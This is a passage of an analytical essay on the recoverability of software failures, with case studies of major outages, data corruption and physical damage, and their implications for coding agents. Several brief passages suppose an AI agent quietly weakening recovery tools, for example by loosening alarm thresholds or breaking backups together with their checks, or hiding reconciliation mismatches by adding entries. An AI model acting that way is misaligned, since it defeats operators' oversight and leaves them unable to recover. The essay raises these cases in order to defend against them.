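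Sometimes a main system and its backup share only the switch between them, and a fault there can make the backup unusable. On 7 February 2026 a transformer failed at a Microsoft data centre in the western United States. The backup generators started, but a control system fault kept the data centre from switching over to them, and the batteries ran out within minutes. The last affected services recovered about 20 hours later. The published accounts of this outage and the ones below don't attribute any of them to AI.

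### Facebook, October 2021

During routine maintenance on Facebook's backbone, the private network that links its data centres, someone issued a command meant to assess the network's capacity. The command disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a tool for blocking dangerous commands, but a bug in it let this one through (Facebook, 2021). Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert emeritus at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for so much to depend on one tool.

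A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A server that can't reach the data centres stops advertising its own location to the internet, because its connection is probably faulty. That is sensible when one server has a problem, but this time they all lost contact at once and stopped advertising their locations, so nobody outside could find Facebook.

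Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies. The loss of DNS had also broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the buildings, but security slowed them down, and the equipment was deliberately hard to modify, even in person. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022) in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

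### British air traffic control, August 2023

NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, uses software to extract the British part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. On 28 August 2023 the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the British aviation regulator, the CAA, explains what happened next.

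The software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It chose Deauville in France, which has the code DVL, because the airline's original plan also contained a DVL, but the DVL in the plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down to keep false information from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

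The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them well against a fire or a power cut. But they ran the same software on the same hardware, so β was 1 for a software fault. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said the backup was mainly for hardware failures.

The repair also stalled. A message system kept each flight plan at the front of a queue until the software confirmed that it had processed the plan. Whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the same plan arrived first and stopped the software again. The on-call specialist needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, and then had trouble getting their login verified. NATS called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours after the failure. The company estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

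In the meantime, staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with around 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS kept flights safe by restricting departures, and the review found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and its total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

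DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Software called the Planner regularly writes a new list of the servers that DynamoDB's internet address should lead to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run at separate sites and put the newest list into effect. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, they failed through an unlucky sequence:

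1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old list, which was now in use.

DynamoDB's address for the Northern Virginia region then no longer pointed to any servers. The deletion had also left the system in an inconsistent state, so none of the three Enactors could apply another list, and people had to repair the system by hand. The Enactors ran in separate locations, but they all worked on the same record.

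Engineers found the source within 50 minutes, but some of their internal tools needed DynamoDB, and they had to repair these with temporary fixes before the main recovery could go ahead. For almost three hours, customers also couldn't open a support case, the kind of help that Grigorev later relied on to recover his database. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a separate account system then sent it invalid responses, so it locked out legitimate users.

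DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had fallen so far behind that its repair jobs expired before they finished, and it kept requeueing them. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) points out that the published cause was a defect in automation and involved no AI-written code.

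### Azure, twice in 2026

On 23 July 2026, Microsoft set out to repair one optical device in its fibre network in the West US region. *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26*, by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, discusses Microsoft's review of the outage that followed. A defect in the software that works out what a repair will affect expanded the job to every optical device connecting one data centre to the outside. A safety check was supposed to confirm that one of two routes would stay open. It checked each device separately and missed the effect of isolating them all, because its designers had not expected a request that covered a whole data centre.

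The automation withdrew the network routes, and traffic could no longer enter or leave the region. An automated rollback system detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but every attempt failed because the system depended on the same connection. Barua reports in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* that engineers started a rollback after three hours and finished it in 41 minutes, and that all of Microsoft's services had recovered after nearly five hours. Barua's company, which sells outage monitoring, tracked 19 dependent services at other firms, and 16 of them still had open incidents when Microsoft's services had recovered.

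In the other case, on 2 February 2026, an automated job was removing public access from storage that shouldn't have had it. Because of a data error, it also blocked public access to storage that Azure's virtual machines needed during set-up. Microsoft ran the job region by region, as its safety rules require, but this could limit the damage only if something could stop the job between stages. A defect in the health assessment let the mistake spread quickly across regions.

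Engineers tested the reversal in one region, then applied it region by region. The reversal worked, but the waiting jobs all resumed at once and overloaded the service that lets cloud software prove its identity. Automatic retries added to the load and spread the problem to a second region. Engineers added capacity twice without success, then cut off all traffic and gradually restored it. This second failure lasted almost six hours.

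The February outage also disrupted GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent and GitHub Actions, which companies use to test and release code. A company that planned to repair its software with the agent and release the repair through GitHub could have lost both at once.

### Hochstein's conjecture

In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, Hochstein proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to deal with a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose is to improve reliability. In one of his three examples from AWS, a memory leak in the software that monitored storage servers contributed to a major outage in 2012.

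The July outage fits both halves of the conjecture, since it began with a small repair and got past a faulty safety check. Facebook's self-withdrawing DNS servers fit the second half. But these outages are a poor test, because they are notable partly because their safeguards failed. The pattern also has a less alarming explanation. Safeguards stop most simple faults, so nearly any fault that becomes a major incident must have got past one or triggered one. The conjecture could be true even if safeguards prevent far more harm than they cause, as Microsoft's figures for Gandalf suggest they do.

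A company could test the idea by classifying all its major incidents over several years and checking whether they involved repairs or safeguards more often than its minor incidents did. If so, extra safeguards may be making small failures rarer while adding new ways for large ones to happen. That would weaken the sceptic's argument, which depends mostly on protection against large failures.

### When coding agents edit the recovery tools

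Clearing up small incidents and adjusting safety systems are both jobs that a company might give to a coding agent. The files involved look like any others in the repository, and a reasonable-looking edit can do hidden damage:

- **Infrastructure code.** An agent merges two similar sets of permissions to simplify the code, and the account that runs the live database can now delete the backups too.
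- **Runbooks** (written instructions for emergencies). An agent rewrites the steps for restoring service so that they start from a dashboard that runs on the servers being restored.
- **Alarm thresholds.** Someone asks an agent to reduce false alarms, and it raises the limit on failed requests from 1% to 5%. The faulty canary in the clinic example, with 3% of requests failing, would no longer raise an alarm.
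- **Backup jobs.** An agent renames a database. The backup script can't find the old name, saves an empty file every night and reports success.

All four edits are in Git, so engineers could easily reverse them if they knew about them. But the defects are latent, and a staged rollout may never run the recovery code, in which case a healthy canary provides no evidence that recovery still works. Ordinary monitoring doesn't help much either. Brooker (2016) explains that a system with spare parts can lose them one after another while looking healthy from outside, because outside checks detect only whether the service is working. Hochstein argues in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* that rare types of change are more dangerous than common ones, because companies invest less in tools for them and people get less practice with them.

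The time between tests therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that a backup job breaks silently at random, λ times a year on average, and that engineers test and repair it every *T* years. The chance that it is broken when an emergency comes is

1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

| Restore tests | Job breaks once in four years | Job breaks once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1% | 4% |
| Every year | 12% | 37% |
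| Never, five years after set-up | 71% | 99% |

The rates are invented, but they show how agents could weaken recovery just by changing this code more often. A firm that tests monthly could tolerate a fourfold rise in breakages, but one that tests yearly would have more than a one-in-three chance of having no working backup in an emergency.

None of the accidents described so far is a documented case of an agent quietly damaging a recovery tool that people later needed. In the nearest cases, such as PocketOS and the stock-options files, the agent destroyed a backup or Git store along with the data, and the loss was obvious at once. An incident in Amazon's retail business came closer to the runbook example. By Amazon's account, which Hall summarises, an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because nobody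 notices a damaged recovery tool until they need it. Even then, the incident review may record only that the backup was empty, not who or what last edited the script.

Agents could also help by checking every night that each command in a runbook still exists, a tedious task that people tend to put off.

### What it takes to keep a way back in

The sceptic can fairly reply that engineers ended all of these outages within a day. At Facebook they went to the buildings, at NATS they phoned the manufacturer, and at AWS they corrected the records by hand. Premise 3 requires only that one adequate recovery route survive. The remedies are ways to ensure that one does, and all of them have drawbacks.

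An offline backup that neither the agents nor the usual administrators can reach is often older than the online copies and slower to restore. Someone else also has to look after its separate passwords and encryption keys, and if they lose the keys, the backup is useless.

Facebook had an out-of-band network for emergencies, but it went down with the main one. To be useful, an emergency network needs its own connections, logins and address lookup system. It also gives attackers another way in. Facebook considered slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for stronger everyday security, which is reasonable for a social network, but an ambulance service might put faster recovery first. One cheap alternative is to store the information needed for recovery on the machine itself. Azure's network gateways used settings stored this way to reconnect on 30 September 2026.

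NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar. It told the CAA review that the main obstacle to doing this more widely was the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second version. The review asked NATS to reconsider its policy. According to the CAA's *Addendum* (2026), all 34 of the review's recommendations are now complete or part of continuing practice, but NATS may have reconsidered the policy without changing the flight-plan backup to different software.

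Coding agents could make a second version cheaper to write, but the safety checks would still be expensive, and two versions written by the same model might contain the same mistake. At NATS, it would have been simpler to keep the backup from receiving the flight plan that had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

NATS calculated that keeping system specialists at both its control centres at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5–16.9 million a year. To justify that expense, the 2023 failure would have to recur every four to nine years, even if the specialists could prevent all of the harm, and they would probably have saved only a few hours. The review recommended extra cover during busy periods, which seems a better use of the money. However, most of the harm fell on airlines and passengers, so NATS has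 less reason to pay for prevention than if it bore the whole loss.

Companies can prepare for such failures with full restore drills. Facebook regularly runs "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These helped in its 2021 outage because the engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually. Switching everything on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. But they had never practised losing the backbone, the failure that locked them out. AWS is adding tests of the recovery process that broke down in October 2025.

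For a smaller organisation, a good drill would start with empty servers and a new laptop that has no access to the usual network or passwords. The team would then try to rebuild one important service from the offline backup and write down everything they needed. This takes days of skilled work, and practising on live systems can cause an outage. Drills also have limits. In *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, Stiefel's interview with Hochstein, the two discuss how automated fault injection can give a system basic robustness but can't replace the understanding that engineers gain from dealing with complicated real failures.

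Between drills, organisations that let agents edit recovery code could run a simpler automated check whenever a backup script or its permissions change. The check would restore the latest backup to a spare server and compare its record count with the live database's. It should run under an account that the agent can't use, because otherwise the agent could break both the backup and the check in the same edit.

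## Can corrupted data and its consequences be undone?

A restored backup can have as many records as the live database even when many of those records are wrong. When an agent deletes a table, as in several of the accidents described earlier, users see empty screens within minutes. But when data is silently corrupted, the screens look normal while wrong data accumulates in the backups.

To recover from corrupted balances, a bank needs a copy of its data from before the corruption began. It also needs a way to reconstruct the transactions made since then, because customers have kept paying bills and receiving wages.

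### Forty days of wrong records

Suppose a payments company handles 2 million transactions a day and keeps each daily backup for 30 days. A faulty change starts corrupting some records, and nobody notices for 40 days. The oldest backup then dates from ten days after the change, so the company has no clean copy. It also has 40 × 2 million = 80 million suspect records. The fault may have damaged only one in 1,000 of them, but the company doesn't know which.

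Keeping backups for 90 days would have preserved a clean copy. But restoring that copy alone would lose all 80 million transactions, most of them correct. Keeping backups longer also costs money, and privacy law may limit how long a company can keep personal data.

Engineers can rebuild the missing period from an append-only log, which lets programs add entries but not change or remove old ones. If the company logs each payment instruction as it arrives, engineers can repair the program, start from the clean copy and process the instructions again. Processing 80 million instructions at 2,000 a second would take about 11 hours. This fails if the data was corrupted before it was logged. If the company's phone app turned £100 into £1,000 before sending the instruction, the log contains the wrong figure.

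Reconciliation means comparing records with those that another party keeps of the same transactions. If the company checked its records against those of its customers' banks every day, it would probably find the corruption within a day, when 2 million records would be suspect and 29 backups would still be clean. It could also take the right figures from the banks' records. PocketOS's founder did something similar by hand when he rebuilt car rental bookings from card payments and emails.

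| Arrangement | Found after | Suspect records | Clean copy | Way to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days of backups | 40 days | 80 million | No | No |
| 90 days of backups | 40 days | 80 million | Yes | No |
| 90 days of backups and an append-only log | 40 days | 80 million | Yes | Yes, if the logged instructions are right |
| 30 days of backups and daily reconciliation | 1 day | 2 million | Yes | Yes, from the banks' records |

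A simple model shows how retention and detection compare. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and the average wait is *m* days, the chance that corruption outlasts *R* days of backups is about

e^(−*R*/*m*).

With an average wait of 20 days before detection and 30 days of backups, the company would have a 22% chance of losing every clean copy. Keeping backups for 90 days would cut this to 1%. Reducing the average wait to five days, still with 30 days of backups, would cut it to 0.2% and leave a quarter as many suspect records. The model is optimistic because some faults get past every check and last for years.

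### The FAA's backups, January 2023

Some backups can copy bad data immediately, which leaves almost no time to notice a mistake. A standby database, for example, continually copies the live one so that it can take over at once.

In January 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had three backup databases for NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots of hazards such as a closed runway. *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, given to a Senate committee, describes how the service became unreliable late on 10 January and technicians switched to a backup. By early morning the system appeared to be working, but the data still had formatting problems, and the FAA decided to rebuild the databases. Nolen stopped all departures in the United States at about 7:15 Eastern Time and lifted the order at 9:07.

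The outage affected more than 10,500 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA blames contractor for recent outage that affected thousands of flights* (2023). Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the outage led to one of only two national ground stops since September 2001. The other, in November 2026, followed a telecommunications outage.

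The 2023 failure involved both deleted and corrupted data. The FAA (2023) first traced the failure to "a damaged database file". Eight days later, it said contractors had accidentally deleted files while correcting the synchronisation between the live database and a backup. It found no sign of an attack and didn't mention AI.

The FAA kept aircraft on the ground so it could check the safety information. If a notice about a closed runway might be missing or garbled, pilots can't safely rely on the other notices either. The FAA could wait because aircraft on the ground are safe.

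The agency has since added a delay before changes reach a backup, and it requires more than one person to oversee work on the database. A one-hour delay, for example, would give staff that long to stop a bad change from spreading. This is a good defence against an accidental deletion, but it would not have helped the payments company, whose data corruption lasted 40 days.

### The Sybil scenario

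*Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes a hypothetical case of silent data corruption at thousands of companies. The researchers, mostly at the University of Cambridge, invented a firm called Sybil, whose database software has about half the world market and 300,000 business customers. An employee who has turned against global capitalism changes how the software does certain arithmetic, making some results wrong by up to 10%. The error occurs only when a number in the calculation matches the last three digits of the computer's serial number. Sybil then sends the change to its customers in a routine upgrade.

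When users report strange results, support staff try the same calculation on another machine and get the right answer. Companies blame the hardware and replace the server, which appears to solve the problem because the new server has a different serial number. In the standard version of the scenario, Sybil finds the cause after 15 months. By then the wrong data has spread to other systems and the backups.

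Sybil's repair stops new errors but doesn't correct the old ones. Some companies restore their last clean backup and lose many months of work. Most have no clean backup, and a few have to ask their customers for information to rebuild their records.

Ruffle and colleagues estimated that the world would lose $4.5 trillion of economic output over five years in the standard version and $15 trillion in the worst. They put the loss from the 2007–2008 financial crisis at $20 trillion. The two most severe versions assume equally large shocks to the economy, but the corruption lasts 15 months in one and 24 in the other. The extra nine months raise the loss from $8.8 trillion to $15 trillion.

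These figures come from a stress test, an exercise to help companies and insurers see how they would cope, and the researchers say it is not a prediction. They chose the size of the shocks to productivity, share prices and consumer spending, then fed them into a model of the world economy, so the totals depend heavily on those choices. They describe the scenario as a one-in-100-year event but based this only very roughly on expert opinion.

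The scenario supports the sceptic on one important point. The saboteur leaves payroll, invoices and stock control mostly alone because accountants' daily checks would quickly expose errors there. She targets software that designs parts, sets prices or makes forecasts, which usually has no second set of records to check against. Real errors of this kind can also last a long time. Ruffle and colleagues cite National Australia Bank, which took a $2.2 billion loss in 2001 after an error in a financial model had gone unnoticed for two years.

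A coding agent's mistake would probably be easier to trace than the saboteur's work, because it would usually give the same wrong answer on every machine and nobody would have hidden it on purpose. But engineers can't trace a mistake that nobody reports. Ruffle and colleagues recommend that companies resolve every unexplained error, which costs much less than their other main suggestion, running databases from two different vendors side by side.

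### Horizon

Reconciliation also depends on what an organisation does when the records disagree. Faults in Horizon, the computer system Britain's Post Office used for its branch accounts, produced what Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the public inquiry, called an "illusory shortfall in branch accounts", in a request quoted by the website Post Office Scandal. The Post Office treated the shortfall as real and held the subpostmasters, who ran the branches, responsible for it.

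About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Some went to prison. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that the inquiry found at least 59 people contemplated suicide and more than 13 may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Horizon is much older than coding agents, and AI had no part in the scandal.

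The corruption lasted so long partly because people in authority defended the data. The inquiry found that several senior people at the Post Office knew Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). Subpostmasters who had counted the cash and disagreed with the computer were an independent check on it, but the Post Office treated their disagreement as evidence against them. So the recoverability argument's first premise holds only if the people who notice a fault can make the organisation act.

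An engineer can correct a branch balance in seconds, but quashing a conviction and paying compensation cannot give back years in prison or a life. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some people died before they received any compensation. These permanent losses are the harm *u* in the earlier formula, and they kept growing for as long as the Post Office trusted Horizon's figures.

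### Effects outside the database

Restoring a database often can't undo the worst damage that wrong data has caused. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may have spent it. After a leak, a patient can change a password but can't make a diagnosis private again. A lender that refused a mortgage because of a corrupted credit record can reconsider, but someone else may have bought the house. The lender also has to find the people it wrongly refused, which it can do only if it recorded the data behind each decision.

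*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides the actions of AI agents into five classes by how reversible they are. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to the clinic from earlier sections.

| Class | What recovery involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Reading the appointments list |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private draft after saving a copy |
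| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result and a known, limited cost | Hiring a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside body, or open-ended effort | Changing who can log in to patient records |
| R4, irreversible | No adequate remedy | Emailing a diagnosis to the wrong person |

An action counts as restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user already has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. The last condition is often not met even when a backup works perfectly. If a clinic's software shows patients the wrong appointment times for a morning, engineers can restore the right times, but some patients will already have missed their appointments.

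Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible. The share of agents' actions that are irreversible may be much lower, because agents may use the safer tools far more often. The ratings are drafts written with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, the new ratings matched the drafts in 75 cases and were more pessimistic in 67. Either the drafts were too optimistic or the classes are hard to apply consistently.

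Their experiments are more solid and show how recovery can destroy good data. In one, the researchers simulated an agent's edit to a file, followed by a colleague's edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed both edits every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

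Something similar happened in a database test. The simulated agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the old state would have shown a perfect recovery. The researchers picked small artificial cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery goes wrong in practice. But the payments company would face the same problem with 80 million records, since a plain restore would delete the correct transactions along with the corrupt ones.

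Agents can be required to ask a person before any action they can't simply reverse. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent sessions. It would have interrupted them 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per session. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval tire people and lead them to approve without much thought. They recommend saving requests for actions with serious consequences.

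Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system monitors and records the agent's actions, two clearly described a means of recovery, and one clearly described how people could challenge an action. Companies may have safeguards that they don't describe in public. But people need a way to challenge the record, because those harmed by Horizon were often the first to know that it was wrong.

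### When a restored agent acts twice

Restoring a system can also repeat actions it took before the failure. Suppose an agent pays a supplier at 10:05 and crashes a minute later. Engineers restart it from a 10:00 checkpoint, a saved copy of its memory and progress. The invoice now looks unpaid, so the agent pays it again. The payments company could also send duplicate payments if it reprocessed 80 million instructions without first switching off outgoing payments.

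Engineers usually prevent duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can refuse a second request with the same one. This works well for ordinary programs, which send an identical request when they retry. But a language model may rewrite the request with a new reference, and the bank would then treat it as a new payment. Taking the reference from the invoice is safer.

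Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that records an agent's irreversible actions and uses the record to limit what the agent can retry after a restore. Such a record has to be stored outside the checkpoint, because otherwise the restore would erase the evidence that a payment had gone out.

An agent's memory can also bring the corruption back. Suppose the agent has noted that a column of amounts is in pence when it is in pounds. Engineers restore the database, but the agent then reads its old note and wrongly converts the amounts again. The engineers need to repair the agent's notes as well as the data.

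*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information from one task to the next. It found more work on how agents store and retrieve that information than on how to recover when it is wrong, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability". The survey covers published research, so companies may have built more recovery tools than it found.

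### Could corruption reach a whole society?

Data corruption would cause an unrecoverable catastrophe only if it affected an essential service, outlasted the clean copies, and left no other records good enough to rebuild from. Money is fairly well protected against this. If a large bank's balances were wrong, its customers, their employers and other banks would all have records that didn't match. Reconciling them could take months and cost billions, but most of the information would still exist.

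Records that only one organisation keeps are more vulnerable. A hospital's list of allergies is an example, because a patient may not remember a childhood reaction. A pharmacy may have the same list, but if it copied the list from the hospital, it also copied any mistakes in it. Engineering calculations and some government files have the same weakness.

Lasting harm from corrupted data would probably stay within sectors whose records can't be reconciled. The harm would reach a whole society only if many organisations in such a sector made the same mistake, or depended on one supplier that made it, and then acted on the wrong data for months. Even the worst version of the Sybil scenario is a deep recession, with no mass deaths or permanent loss of an essential service. Incidents involving coding agents provide little evidence either way, because Cyera's collection of them probably misses many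 silent failures.

Agents could also weaken reconciliation. If the same model writes the software on both sides of a transaction, both sides may make the same rounding error, and their records will still agree. An agent told to clear mismatches might add entries until the totals match, which would hide the best evidence of a fault. Organisations can prevent this by letting agents investigate mismatches but not post corrections.

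Regulators could test how exposed a sector is. Each hospital, for example, would plant a few hundred known errors in a copy of its records, put the copy through its usual checks, and count the days until staff found them. A hospital that took 60 days to find most of the errors but kept its backups for only 30 would know it needed to improve its checks or keep its backups longer.

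## When does a software failure cause physical damage?

A software failure can cause physical harm by four routes:

1. Software drives a machine past its limits.
2. A bad update or command leaves devices unable to start.
3. Software in control of an aircraft or a medical machine injures people before anyone can intervene.
4. A service stops, and people who depend on it come to harm.

Some of the cases below were attacks and others were accidents. Investigators have not attributed any of them to AI.

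### Machines driven past their limits

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) linked it to Iran's replacement of about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Deleting the program could prevent further damage, but Iran still had to replace the broken machines. It did, and the plant went on enriching uranium.

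Stuxnet was an attack by people who had studied their target in detail. An accident is much less likely to produce such a destructive sequence. Suppose a machine has three settings with ten positions each, and only one combination breaks it. A fault that scrambled all three settings at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing that combination. Otherwise, the machine might run badly, stop, or trip a protective device.

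Coding agents make systematic mistakes, though. An agent that confuses psi with bar might set the pressure limit for a tank built for 145 psi at 145 bar, which is more than 14 times too high. It could repeat the mistake at every plant where it wrote a similar program.

Accidents are also more dangerous in machines that normally run close to their limits. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, a number in the navigation software grew too large for the space set aside for it. The main and backup navigation computers ran identical software, so both shut down. The flight computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke apart about 40 seconds after launch. Nobody was hurt, but rolling back the software could not have saved the rocket.

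### Devices that no longer start

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite internet modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they overwrote data that the modems needed to join the network but did not damage any electrical parts, and a factory reset could fully restore a modem. The network was stable again within several days. Some modems were repaired over the air, but replacing others was quicker, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by 30 March. Even if a technician can restore each device in a workshop, recovery may take weeks when the devices are spread across thousands of homes.

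The attack also affected 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which The Record describes as malfunctioning. Their manufacturer, Enercon, said at the time that the turbines were still generating power but that it could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

Some of the damage was harder to undo when attackers hit Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025. At more than 30 wind and solar farms, they damaged the controllers that grid companies use to supervise substations, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The farms kept producing electricity. But the grid operator could not monitor or control them as intended, according to an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA quoted by CyberScoop. CERT Polska also found that in two cases, protection relays, which disconnect equipment when there is an electrical fault, shut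 down and could not restart.

CISA warned in an alert, reproduced by Manufacturing Business Technology, that attackers can permanently damage industrial devices that don't verify their firmware, the built-in software a device needs to start. It advised operators to plan for equipment that stays out of service.

The attackers also tried to wipe computers at a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. They got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people, where a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the operators responded quickly enough to keep the outage short, and nobody lost heating.

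This is probably the easiest of the four routes to take by accident, because a manufacturer can disable its own devices with one faulty firmware update. A coding agent could write that firmware or the script that distributes it. Staged rollout is a good defence because it is obvious when a device doesn't start. Manufacturers can also keep the old firmware on the device, so that the device can start from it if the new firmware fails.

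### Software that injures people directly

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people. On both flights, a flight-control program called MCAS received false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used, and a Lion Air crew with the same fault did so the day before the first crash and landed safely. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in the second crash also switched it off, but at high speed they couldn't bring the nose up by hand, and the plane crashed six minutes after takeoff.

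The 737 MAX crashes were accidents, and the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, did roughly what its designers had specified. Airlines had never flown the 737 MAX without MCAS, so Boeing had no safe earlier version to roll back to. The US grounding lasted 20 months while Boeing redesigned the software and regulators decided on wiring changes and new pilot training.

In September 2026, Boeing found a risk in the latest flight management software for the same aircraft, but it did have an earlier version to return to. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*, airlines were refusing to use the new version, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft while it worked on the problem.

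### Harm from a stopped service

*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) studies what happens to patients when ransomware disables a hospital's computers. It uses records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, to compare attacked hospitals with hospitals that were not attacked. The number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The paper estimates that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

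Those deaths count toward *u*, the harm that no repair can undo. The total is small, but in a country with 500,000 people in hospital, one extra death per 100 would mean 5,000 deaths. That rough estimate could be too high, because Medicare patients are mostly old, or too low, because an attacked hospital can usually send patients to nearby hospitals whose computers still work.

There is less evidence about deaths from accidental outages. Researchers at the University of California San Diego reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 759 of 2,232 US hospitals had computer service interruptions detectable over the internet after CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. CrowdStrike disputed the findings. The researchers didn't measure patient outcomes, so we don't know whether the outage raised death rates.

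### The slowest repair sets the recovery time

If a service needs several repairs, and crews can work on all of them at once, the recovery time is

*r* = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *rₙ*),

where each *rᵢ* is the time for one repair. If one repair can't start until another has finished, their times add up instead. Restoring the software in an hour rather than a day is worth almost nothing to a town that is waiting two years for a transformer.

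| What needed repair | How long it took or takes |
|---|---|
| Flight-control software on an Airbus A320, by returning to the earlier version | About two hours per aircraft |
| Tens of thousands of Viasat modems | Replacements still going out after nearly five weeks |
| Boeing 737 MAX, with no safe earlier version | 20 months |
| A large power transformer ordered in 2025 | About two and a half years on average |

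*How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) contrasts the Colonial Pipeline, which was working again within five days of a cyberattack, with a Ukrainian wind farm that was still out of service nine months after a missile strike. This contrast supports the recoverability argument only if the software failure leaves the equipment intact.

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity as it moves through the grid, are among the slowest parts to replace. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and the biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and at 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. The International Energy Agency reported the same year that some orders took up to four years.

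Much of that time is spent waiting for factory space. In an emergency, a government could move urgent orders to the front of the queue, and grid companies could use spares or take transformers from less important sites. A region that lost three transformers might therefore wait months rather than years. If it lost 300, moving up the queue wouldn't help much, because factories can build only a limited number each year.

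### Interlocks and safe states

Sceptics can reply that protection against physical damage often comes from devices that don't depend on the control software, such as interlocks, which prevent dangerous actions, and relief valves, which release excess pressure. If the agent in the earlier example set the tank's limit to 145 bar, a spring-loaded valve would still open at the pressure the tank was built for.

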